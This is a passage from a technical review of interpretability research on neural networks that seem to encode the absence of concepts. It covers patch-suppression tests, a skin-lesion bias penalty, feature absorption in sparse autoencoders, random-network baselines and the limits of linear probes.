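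The problem is worse for the transformer, which has one activation vector, or token, for each square of the image and an extra token from which it predicts the class. This extra token hardly reacted to the patches, so the researchers used the lowest activation among all the tokens instead. A single token in the corner can lower that minimum, even if the rest of the image is unaffected. The minimum also cannot register a local increase, which may be why the most activating patches seem to do nothing. Since the extra token barely changed, the transformer's result is weak evidence that encoded absences affect its predictions.

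### Would an untrained network pass?

Hesse and colleagues select patches for their low activation and then find that inserting them into other images lowers the activation. This makes the test partly circular. A patch with a low activation by itself might have had no effect inside another image, but some drop is very likely. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the window has 144 possible positions in each photograph, which gives 7.2 million patches over 50,000 photographs. If a channel's values over these patches followed a bell curve, the lowest would be about five standard deviations below the average, while most random patches would be within two.

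The random patches control for covering a corner, but not for choosing patches that least activate the channel. A better comparison would use patches that least activate a different channel. These would be just as extreme, and they would show whether the suppression is specific to the channel or whether certain patches suppress almost everything.

Signed weights also make suppression likely. A unit that receives only positive inputs can still fall far below its average if some of its weights are negative. In a typical untrained network, about half the weights are negative, and training does not change this proportion much. In the ImageNet-trained networks that Hamblin and colleagues examined, only a slight majority of the weights were negative.

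An untrained network would almost certainly pass the test in the first layer. Each unit there takes a weighted sum of pixels, so if a pattern raises the sum above its value for plain grey, the same pattern with reversed colours lowers it by the same amount. This is true of any weights, and it may account for part of the strong effect in the first stage of ResNet-50. In later layers, whether an untrained network passes depends on how differently it responds to different patches. Hesse and colleagues do not report the test on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to training.

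Researchers have run this kind of control for other methods, with mixed results. The 2016 paper *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* presents textures and other visualisations made with a random-weight network. It argues that a visualisation that works equally well without training explains the architecture, not what the network has learned.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) generated sets of images for units in VGG-19, with every image in a set strongly activating the same unit. Its method could make the images in a set at least twice as different from one another, and sometimes a hundred times, while keeping at least 90% of the activation. This was not possible in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the property did require training. A similar comparison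 for encoded absences would measure the drop in both networks, relative to how much each channel normally varies.

### From activations to predictions

Hesse and colleagues tested whether lowering a channel's activation changes ResNet-50's predictions. For each validation image that the network classified correctly, they found the channel that contributed most to the prediction and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border of the image. The predicted class changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

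Most of this difference may have causes other than absence. A patch that suppresses a setter channel may show the face of another animal, and the network may recognise that animal. Eight patches can also cover more than a third of the image. To exclude evidence for other classes, the researchers repeated the test with each activation capped at its value for the original image. The prediction then changed for 8.2% of images with the least-activating patches and 3.5% with random ones.

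This difference of 4.7 percentage points is the best evidence that suppression affects predictions in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, though it is much smaller than the original difference of 76 points. Hesse and colleagues consider the 4.7 points a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel, and patches that suppress several important channels might have a greater effect.

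The remaining difference could still overstate suppression. A random patch may mildly activate the important channel, which would partly make up for the area the patch covers. The least activating patches don't activate the channel, so they could change more predictions even without suppressing it. Patches with a value near zero for that channel would be a useful third condition, because they neither activate nor suppress it.

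### Do channels exclude sibling classes?

The example of the setter and the spaniel implies that channels mainly encode the absence of closely related classes. To look for this in ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues identified the channels that matter for each class, defined as those that account for at least 5% of its positive attribution. For each of these channels, they compared the most activating patches from that class with the least activating patches from the whole validation set.

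The researchers present three channels, all with the expected pattern. One responds to border collies, and Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. The researchers suggest that this helps the network recognise a border collie whose snout is partly hidden, because the image shows no sign of a Leonberger. They also ran the least activating patches through the same ResNet-50. In each of the three groups, it assigned at least one patch to a related class: an eft (a young newt), a German shepherd and a squirrel monkey.

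This evidence is qualitative, as Hesse and colleagues say, and they selected it by hand. For each channel, they chose three patches that showed a single concept from among the eight most extreme. For two of the channels, they also print all eight patches, which include several different concepts. They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence because it recurs across channels and ImageNet has many classes. But they don't report how many channels they inspected or how many had the pattern.

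Dogs, at least, may well appear by coincidence. More than a tenth of ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a random set of eight photographs includes a dog at least 57% of the time. Newts and monkeys belong to smaller groups and would appear less often by chance.

The tense images suggest that dogs may suppress a border collie channel for a reason other than being siblings of the border collie. In deep layers of InceptionV1, a dog face can both excite and inhibit most of the features in a sample. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, dog faces could be among the least activating patches for many channels, including those unrelated to dogs.

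Small sets of examples can also mislead, as the history of feature visualisation shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that the images with the highest values along random directions seem to have as much in common as those that maximise single units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later counted how many visual concepts matched the units of a trained network, and found that rotating the axes reduced the number significantly. The systematic count revealed a difference between units and other directions that the small sets of images had not shown.

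A count could also settle the question about siblings. For every important channel, a researcher could record the proportion of the least activating patches that come from sibling classes, and compare it with the proportion for randomly chosen channels and for random groups of classes of the same size. There is good reason to expect sibling classes to be overrepresented, since cross-entropy training mostly corrects confusion between similar classes. But the three examples do not show how often this happens.

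### Skin lesions and a colourful patch

In the most convincing experiment, Hesse and colleagues knew in advance which absence to look for. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to use them instead of the lesion. The researchers exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. They then trained a network in three ways on 1,168 images, half benign and half malignant.

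The first network had no protection against the bias. For the second, they used an established remedy, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever the pixels of the patch contribute to the benign output. The third network also had a penalty for their contribution to the malignant output:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (patch attribution for benign + patch attribution for malignant)

Each attribution is an average of absolute values over the pixels of the patch, so the penalty applies to positive and negative contributions alike. The constant λ sets its strength. Since only benign training images contain a patch, the last term is a non-target attribution. These are the accuracies on new images, averaged over five runs:

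| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for benign output | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, the network classified almost entirely by the patch. With the established penalty, it largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Average accuracy on test images without patches rose from 0.51 to 0.77, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 0.88 to 0.17 when the researchers added a patch to them.

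With two classes, lowering the malignant logit has the same effect as raising the benign one, so penalizing only the benign logit does not prevent the network from lowering the malignant one.

The hardest test inverts the bias, so that malignant lesions have a patch and benign ones do not. Average accuracy was 0.02 without a penalty, 0.41 with the penalty for the benign output and 0.59 with both penalties. Much of this improvement would not have appeared in an attribution measure, because on images with the original bias, the share of attribution inside the patch was 0.08 with one penalty and 0.07 with two.

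Hesse and colleagues conclude that the double penalty largely removes the bias, because the third network's accuracy on images without patches, 0.81, equals that of a network trained on unbiased data. The inverted test does not support such a strong conclusion. A network that ignored the patch would do about equally well with and without it, but the third network's accuracy on malignant lesions still drops from 0.88 to 0.43 when a patch is present. The researchers also chose λ using unbiased images, which someone with only biased data would not have.

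As a direct check, the researchers added a patch to malignant images, just as they had to the benign training images. The average malignant output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. This avoids the main weakness of the ImageNet test because they chose the concept before measuring its effect, rather than searching millions of patches for the lowest activation.

Two variations gave similar but less uniform results. When only half of the training images followed the bias, average accuracy on the inverted test was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the established penalty and 0.64 with both, so most of the gain came from the penalty on absence. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60. The established penalty accounted for most of that gain, and the penalty on absence added only four percentage points.

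## Features defined by exception in sparse dictionaries

Hesse and colleagues' patch tests examined single channels, but a network that stores features in superposition spreads each one over many channels. Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Some latents appear to stand for a concept with an exception, such as every part of a picture except the rabbit, or every word beginning with S except "short". The network may compute these exceptions, but the autoencoder can also create them, because its training favours using few latents at a time.

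### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

The network under study stays frozen. Let a be the activation vector it produces for one input. The encoder, a single layer of weights and biases followed by a ReLU, turns a into a list of m latent activations z₁, …, z_m. Each latent has a dictionary vector d_i, and the decoder adds these up:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

Here c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce

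‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the layer has dimensions, so without a sparsity constraint there would be countless ways to reconstruct the same activations. Other designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

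Researchers hope that sparse combinations will correspond to meaningful features, but this procedure does not use concepts. They name a latent afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. DINOv2 represents each image by 261 tokens, most of them for image patches, and each token has an activation vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,000 latents, of which eight are active per token on average. Trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images, it accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

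Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different features each time researchers train them. To make the results more stable, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. They approximated the real vectors with 128,000 cluster centres.

In the earlier four-class example, x is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. Because latents cannot be negative, a sparse autoencoder needs two latents with opposite dictionary vectors to represent this one direction. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026, ICLR version) show such pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary, with nearly opposite vectors for white and black shirts, and for a person on the left and on the right. Someone who inspected the latents one at a time would see two detectors and could miss the contrast.

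DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so the researchers used a linear classifier that computes ImageNet logits from its activations. Because the classifier is linear, each latent's contribution to a logit is easy to calculate. If w_k is the weight vector for class k, then

importance of latent i for class k = (average of z_i) × (d_i · w_k)

The average is over tokens and images. Apart from the reconstruction error, deleting the latent would lower the average logit by this product.

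The measure gives higher scores to latents that are active over a large area. Suppose an image has 256 patches and a rabbit covers 64 of them. A latent with an activation of 2 on the rabbit and 0 elsewhere averages 0.5, while a latent with an activation of 0 on the rabbit and 1 elsewhere averages 0.75. If d_i · w_k is the same for both, the second latent scores higher. This is reasonable because the classifier also averages over the patches. But only differences between logits affect the prediction, so a latent that raises the logits for "rabbit", "fox" and "cat" equally gets a high score for all three without helping to distinguish them.

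### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features, which are active over much of the image but not on the object, among the most important latents for many ImageNet classes. In their examples of rabbits, foxes and cats, the Elsewhere feature is among the top three for the class. They describe the pattern as consistent across a wide range of classes but do not count the classes or the features.

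On a photograph of a rabbit, an Elsewhere feature looks like a background detector, but its activation depends on the rabbit. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Fel and colleagues write that these features are active only when the object is present. According to the paper, they vanish when the object is removed.

The evidence for this comes from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the latent's activation changes. Each location's score is the latent's average activation over all the masks that leave that location visible. Each explanation took 8,000 runs of the network. The object consistently received the highest scores, although the latent was active elsewhere.

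This shows that the object affects the feature, but not that the feature is inactive without it. Suppose each mask hides the rabbit half the time, independently of what else it hides, and the feature's activation is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when hidden. The rabbit scores 1 and the background 0.5. If the activation fell only to 0.6 without the rabbit, the scores would be 1 and 0.8, and the rabbit would still stand out. A stronger test of "only when the object is present" would measure how often the feature is active across all validation images of other classes. Fel and colleagues do not report this figure for the Elsewhere features.

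They also masked the image rather than the feature. The importance formula gives how deleting a latent affects the logit, but they do not report whether deleting an Elsewhere feature makes the classifier misclassify rabbits.

### Is it negation?

Fel and colleagues call the Elsewhere features a form of learned negation and summarise the rule as "not the object, but the object exists". The two halves of this rule apply to different things. The object is absent from the patch but present in the image. With the same 256 patches as before, three idealised features show the difference:

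| Feature | On the rabbit | Beside the rabbit | Average with the rabbit | Average without the rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit detector | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "No rabbit on this patch" | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Elsewhere feature | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Adding a rabbit lowers the average of the second feature, which therefore encodes the rabbit's absence, but raises the average of the Elsewhere feature from 0 to 0.75. Since the classifier uses the average, an Elsewhere feature, like the rabbit detector, is evidence that a rabbit is present.

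"Learned negation" is therefore a misleading name for what the feature contributes to classification. The ICLR version more cautiously describes the masking results as suggestive of conditional negation and offers distributed off-object evidence as another interpretation. "Off-object evidence" is the better name because it describes where the feature is active without implying that the network computes a NOT. Fel and colleagues point out that such evidence could be useful when something hides part of the object.

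The gap on the rabbit is still unexplained. The network may suppress the feature there, but the dictionary's sparsity could also produce the gap.

### How sparsity creates an exception

Suppose a parent concept, such as "dog", occurs in 10% of inputs, and its child, such as "Irish setter", occurs in 4% and never without the parent. The network represents the parent and child by perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂, so its activation vector for a setter is f₁ + f₂.

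An autoencoder could learn one latent for each concept, or it could learn one for "parent without child", with the dictionary vector f₁, and another for "parent with child", with the vector f₁ + f₂. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate concepts | Active latents, with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 6% | 1 | 1 |
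| Parent and child | 4% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With the exception, one fewer latent is active whenever the child occurs, so the average number of active latents falls by exactly the child's frequency. The reconstructions are equally good, so the sparsity penalty favours the exception.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They prove that training can move towards it gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent's encoder weights are f₁ − δf₂, and the child latent's dictionary vector is f₂ + δf₁. When both concepts are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

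(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is correct for every δ. The average total activation is 0.04(2 − δ) + 0.06, which falls steadily from 0.14 to 0.10 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so each small step towards absorption reduces the penalty. Many autoencoders keep their dictionary vectors at length 1, which would raise the child latent's activation to √2 at full absorption. The total would then be about 0.117, still less than 0.14.

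At full absorption, adding the child lowers the parent latent's activation from 1 to 0, so by the earlier definition the latent encodes the absence of the child. This happens in the autoencoder, but the network's own activation along f₁ is 1 for every dog, including the setter.

### Absorption in toy data and language models

Chanin and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present. The other two features were unaffected. The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no penalty term, because a latent not used for one feature can be used to reduce the error on another.

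Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is not strict. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 for the parent alone and 0.67 for the parent with the child. Chanin and colleagues call this drop partial absorption, and it also occurred when the parent's strength varied.

For real networks, they chose a property whose correct value is known, the first letter of a word. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is its parent. They studied the language model Gemma-2-2B with a published set of sparse autoencoders. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could correctly output that word's first letter and a linear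 probe could read it from the activations.

A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its dictionary vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Deleting this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's dictionary vector, deleting what remained had no significant effect.

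This is strong evidence that the exception comes from the dictionary and not the model. The model represents "short" as a word that starts with S and uses that information to answer. Someone who saw only the first latent might have concluded that the model treats "short" differently from other words that start with S.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its vector pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter.

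"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to another position in the text. First letters are an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rates may differ for concepts such as "dog" and "setter".

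*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives further evidence by comparing several autoencoders of different sizes, all trained on the same small language model of children's stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. Because the language model was the same, the exception must have come from the larger dictionary.

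### An Elsewhere feature without negation

Absorption could also produce the Elsewhere features. Attention in a vision transformer passes information between patches, so DINOv2 may encode "there is a rabbit in this image" on every patch, along a direction g. Patches that show the rabbit would also contain a second direction r, for "the rabbit is here", making their activation g + r, while background patches would have only g.

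"Rabbit here" (r) implies "rabbit in this image" (g), so r is the child and g the parent. If the rabbit covers 64 of an image's 256 patches, separate latents for g and r would need 320 activations, 256 for g and 64 for r. One latent for g that is inactive on the rabbit and another for g + r that is active only on the rabbit would need 256 in total. The g latent is then active only in images with a rabbit, on every patch except those on the rabbit, which matches the description of an Elsewhere feature.

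Fel and colleagues restricted their dictionary to weighted averages of real activations, which makes this more likely. Every real activation that contains r also contains g, so the dictionary can include g and g + r, but not r alone. Latents cannot be negative and the decoder in their formula has no constant vector, so in this simplified case the only exact reconstruction of a rabbit patch from these two uses g + r alone, and the latent for g must be zero.

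Random masks cannot rule this out, because covering the rabbit would remove g from every patch. A better test would measure how far the activations on rabbit patches, before the autoencoder processes them, extend along the Elsewhere feature's dictionary vector. If they extend about as far as those of background patches in the same image, and much further than those of patches in images without rabbits, the gap comes from the dictionary. Otherwise, DINOv2 itself treats the rabbit's patches as an exception. Until someone runs this test, the features are good evidence that information about the object reaches the background, but weak evidence that the network excludes the object.

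### Nested dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues report that changing the size or sparsity of an autoencoder does not solve the problem. Letter latents in very sparse dictionaries are usually right but miss many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries find more words but make more false detections.

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the smaller ones. In their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and the loss adds up the errors:

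loss = ‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â₅‖²

The full loss has a further term, a standard one that they took from earlier work.

In the dog and setter example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the parent latent. If this latent is active for a setter, it reconstructs f₁ but misses f₂, which leaves a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. The exception therefore adds 0.04 to the smallest dictionary's average error, and is no longer worthwhile unless sparsity matters far more than accuracy.

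Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a BatchTopK autoencoder. On average, 40 latents were active per token in each.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement in absorption was very large and the loss of accuracy was small, but training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka autoencoders also did better when the researchers deleted the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts these advantages but argues that nested training does not fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

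The example shows one reason problems might remain. The smallest dictionary reconstructs setters better if the parent latent's vector includes part of the setter direction, f₂. If the parent latent always has an activation of 1 for dogs, and training weights the smallest and full dictionaries equally, a parent vector of f₁ + 0.25f₂ gives the lowest total error. The "dog" latent then has no exception, but its vector includes part of the setter direction.

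A hierarchy in a nested dictionary also doesn't show by itself that the network uses one. The loss rewards broad features in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the large, so some hierarchy will appear either way. The absorption test avoids this circularity by comparing the latents with a probe trained on the network's activations.

Chanin and colleagues suggest hierarchical sparse coding as another possible remedy. This older technique arranges the dictionary in a tree and allows a child to be active only if its parent is. The rule would prevent the exception directly, but someone has to supply the tree or find a way to learn it. Chanin and colleagues leave testing the idea to future work.

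### When one parent replaces several children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different effect, in which a shared parent latent replaces the latents for its children. It assumes that several children can be present at once, as when a text mentions apples, pears and bananas. Each child's vector is v + αr_i, where v is the shared parent direction, r_i is the direction specific to the child, and α is the size of the specific part. The vectors v and r_i are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1.

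With k children present, separate child latents reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of λk, where λ is now the price of each active latent. A single parent latent costs λ but misses all the specific parts, which adds an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 with two children and 0.375 with three. When only one child is present, using the parent alone never lowers the loss, because it uses just as many latents and adds an error. This effect would therefore not merge setters into "dog" in photographs that each show one dog.

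The theory also suggests a drawback of nested dictionaries. If the smallest dictionary fixes a latent to the parent direction, each child needs another latent for its specific part, which is worthwhile only when λ is below α². That threshold is lower than the one above, so a Matryoshka autoencoder might lose fine distinctions at a smaller λ. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that depends on the first latent matching the parent.

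The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, but this test compared the two strategies' losses directly, so it mainly checks the algebra. Autoencoders trained on simulated data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The researchers also examined existing TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For families of words from WordNet, they measured how much better the dictionary matched the parent's direction than the children's. On families they had not used to develop the measure, this gap followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce the result. The researchers developed this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mainly on family size, but they finalized it before scoring the new families.

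Adding a parent's direction to the layer 6 activations raised the parent category's logits, but adding a child's direction raised them by the same median amount. The dictionary therefore contains directions related to the family, but the test does not show that the model uses a separate parent feature.

### The same scores from random networks

Even a dictionary without absorption may describe the inputs more than the network. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers often score them automatically. They give a language model texts in which a latent is active, and it writes an explanation of the latent. The model then uses this explanation to judge whether the latent is active on marked words in new texts. A good score means the explanation predicts the latent's activations.

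Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on training. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions:

- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and variance
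- the same replacement, but with the trained word vectors at the input and output left in place
- the trained model with random noise as the input for every word, so that a word has no consistent vector

For the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise inputs scored close to chance. For the smaller models, the random networks scored lower. Reconstruction measures were also more similar between trained and random networks than between either and the noise version.

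A random network can score well on interpretability because it still treats the same word consistently. If "rabbit" always enters as the same vector, random layers can leave enough of it intact for a latent to respond to "rabbit", and "responds to the word rabbit" is an easy explanation to confirm. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the spread of each latent's activation over different words. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but mostly kept responding to one word or a few in the random ones. The spread is a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, but here it separates trained from random networks when the interpretability score does not.

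Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their dictionaries with those from randomised networks. The comparison should use the same inputs, autoencoder and scoring method, and random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. Only the difference in scores would count as evidence of learning. A noise control cannot replace this baseline, because it removes the structure of both the inputs and the network.

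For the Elsewhere features, the equivalent baseline would be to train a dictionary on a DINOv2 with random weights and count the latents that are active only around a given kind of object. The count might not be zero, because even a random transformer passes some information between patches. The "short" experiment depends less on such a baseline, because deleting the latent changed the trained model's answer, and a random network has no correct answers that a deletion could change.

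## When a description fits the activations but not the computation

A comparison with random networks can show that training produced a structure, but not that the network uses it to reach its answer. Even the weights that connect a feature to the classes can be described in more than one way.

### Evidence for one class or against the rest

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C, and a feature with the value f. In one version of the network, the feature adds 2f to A's logit. In another, it leaves A's logit alone and subtracts 2f from the logits of B and C. If f is 1 and nothing else affects the logits, the two versions compare as follows:

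| Weights to A, B and C | Logits | Probabilities | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 |
| 0, −2, −2 | 0, −2, −2 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 |

From the weights, the first feature looks like evidence for A and the second like evidence against the rest. The argument against both labels has two premises:

1. Because only differences between logits count, adding the same number to a feature's weights for all classes never changes the probabilities.
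2. Such an addition can turn "evidence for A" into "evidence against B and C".

Output weights alone therefore cannot show which label is right. Training doesn't determine the right label either. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of a feature's output weights at its random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, moves the sum towards zero.

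Centring removes the arbitrary part by subtracting the feature's average weight over all classes. The two versions then have the same weights, which allows comparison between networks. But the centred weights are positive for A and negative for B and C, so they fit both labels. They also depend on the list of classes. If a feature has weights of 3 for "setter", 2 for "spaniel" and 0 for "fireboat", the centred weight for "spaniel" is 0.33. Without "fireboat" on the list, it is −0.5.

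A class with a positive centred weight can become less probable as the feature's activation rises. Its probability increases only if its weight exceeds an average in which each class counts in proportion to its current probability. With the earlier probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%, this average is 2.72, so the feature makes "spaniel" less probable. If all three classes were equally probable, the feature would make "spaniel" more probable.

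A defender of such labels can accept this and restate the claim as a comparison between two classes. In both versions of the three-class network, the feature's contribution to A exceeds its contribution to B by 2f, and this difference doesn't depend on a reference point. Whether the network detects A or excludes the others then depends on what raises and lowers f, and signs are less arbitrary there.

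### Why a hidden unit is harder to flip

Let s be the sum a hidden unit computes before ReLU. For any positive number c, ReLU(cs) = c · ReLU(s), so multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative c doesn't work. If s is 2 and c is −1, the unit outputs 0 instead of 2, and no outgoing weight can recover the 2. With tanh, c = −1 does work, because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s).

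Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, show that if two fully connected ReLU networks of the same shape compute the same function, and one meets certain conditions, their weights can differ only by positive rescaling and by the order of the units in each layer. They prove this by finding each unit's weights from the boundary in input space where the unit's sum changes sign.

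If a ReLU unit's sum stays above zero for every input, a unit that detects the opposite can replace it. The earlier unit ReLU(1 − 0.8 × spaniel cue) meets this condition because it gives 1 without a spaniel and 0.2 with one. If its outgoing weight is w, a plain spaniel detector with an outgoing weight of −0.8w has the same effect once w is added to the next layer's bias. "No spaniel" and "spaniel" are therefore interchangeable descriptions of this unit. ReLU(setter cue − 0.8 × spaniel cue) can't be replaced this way because its sum drops to −0.8 for a spaniel alone, which the ReLU changes to 0.

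The theorem also requires the two functions to be identical. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that networks with nearly the same function can have very different weights. Two classifiers that agree on every test photograph may therefore compute their answers differently, and an exclusion found in one might not exist in the other.

### Information that later layers ignore

The second argument builds on the earlier point that a linear probe shows only which information a layer contains. The next layer applies its own weights to the activations, and the direction the probe uses may have no effect on the result. Barez and colleagues give the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing. A probe can therefore identify animals perfectly in a network that never uses the category.

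In the four-class example, we could give the layer a fourth unit that copies x, the value that separates animals from vehicles, and set all the unit's outgoing weights to zero. A probe on this unit alone would never classify an animal as a vehicle, but changing the unit's activation could not affect any logit.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar gap in a trained network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors. They then trained probes to read the count from individual tokens. To test whether the network used a token, they copied the token's activation from one image into another with a different count and checked whether the network's answer changed.

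| Token and layer | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the activation change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object token, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object token, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Class token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The network predicts its answer from an extra token called the class token. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from an object token, but copying that token had no effect. This held in 20 pairs of images.

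Part of this result follows from the architecture, since an object token can affect the answer only if later layers pass information from it to the class token. In the final layers, the background tokens also carry the count, so changing one object token leaves many copies of the count intact. The experiment shows that this one token doesn't determine the answer, but the network could still use the count in all the object and background tokens together.

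Removing a whole direction is a broader test. Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed it from a language model's activations and measured the change in performance, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that such removals often leave the predictions unchanged. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probes in two other language models and found little overlap between the features that produce a probe's score and those that drive the generated text.

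Probes can still narrow the search for layers where an intervention has a large effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe reached perfect accuracy in layer 5, where intervening along the same direction also had its largest effect. But the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so it could not have identified layer 5 by itself. Huang and Chang's results for the middle layers are also a reason not to discard a layer because a probe does badly there.

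A superclass probe near the output provides very little evidence about how a classifier computes the class, because any classifier that nearly always gets the superclass right must have most of that information in its last layer.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) offers evidence closer to the computation than distances between activations. It compares images by whether their losses rise and fall together when the network's weights change slightly. In InceptionV1, the resulting groups follow the main branches of WordNet. Related classes therefore seem to depend on many of the same weights, which a probe cannot show. But shared detectors for fur or wheels could produce this pattern without any unit for "animal" or "vehicle".

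### Are features the parts of the computation?

Both arguments so far assume that a feature is the right thing to ask about. A more basic objection questions that assumption:

1. A feature is a basic part of the computation only if the network's procedure contains it as a step.
2. Several lists of features can reproduce the same activations.
3. A good fit to the activations does not show which list, if any, contains the steps.

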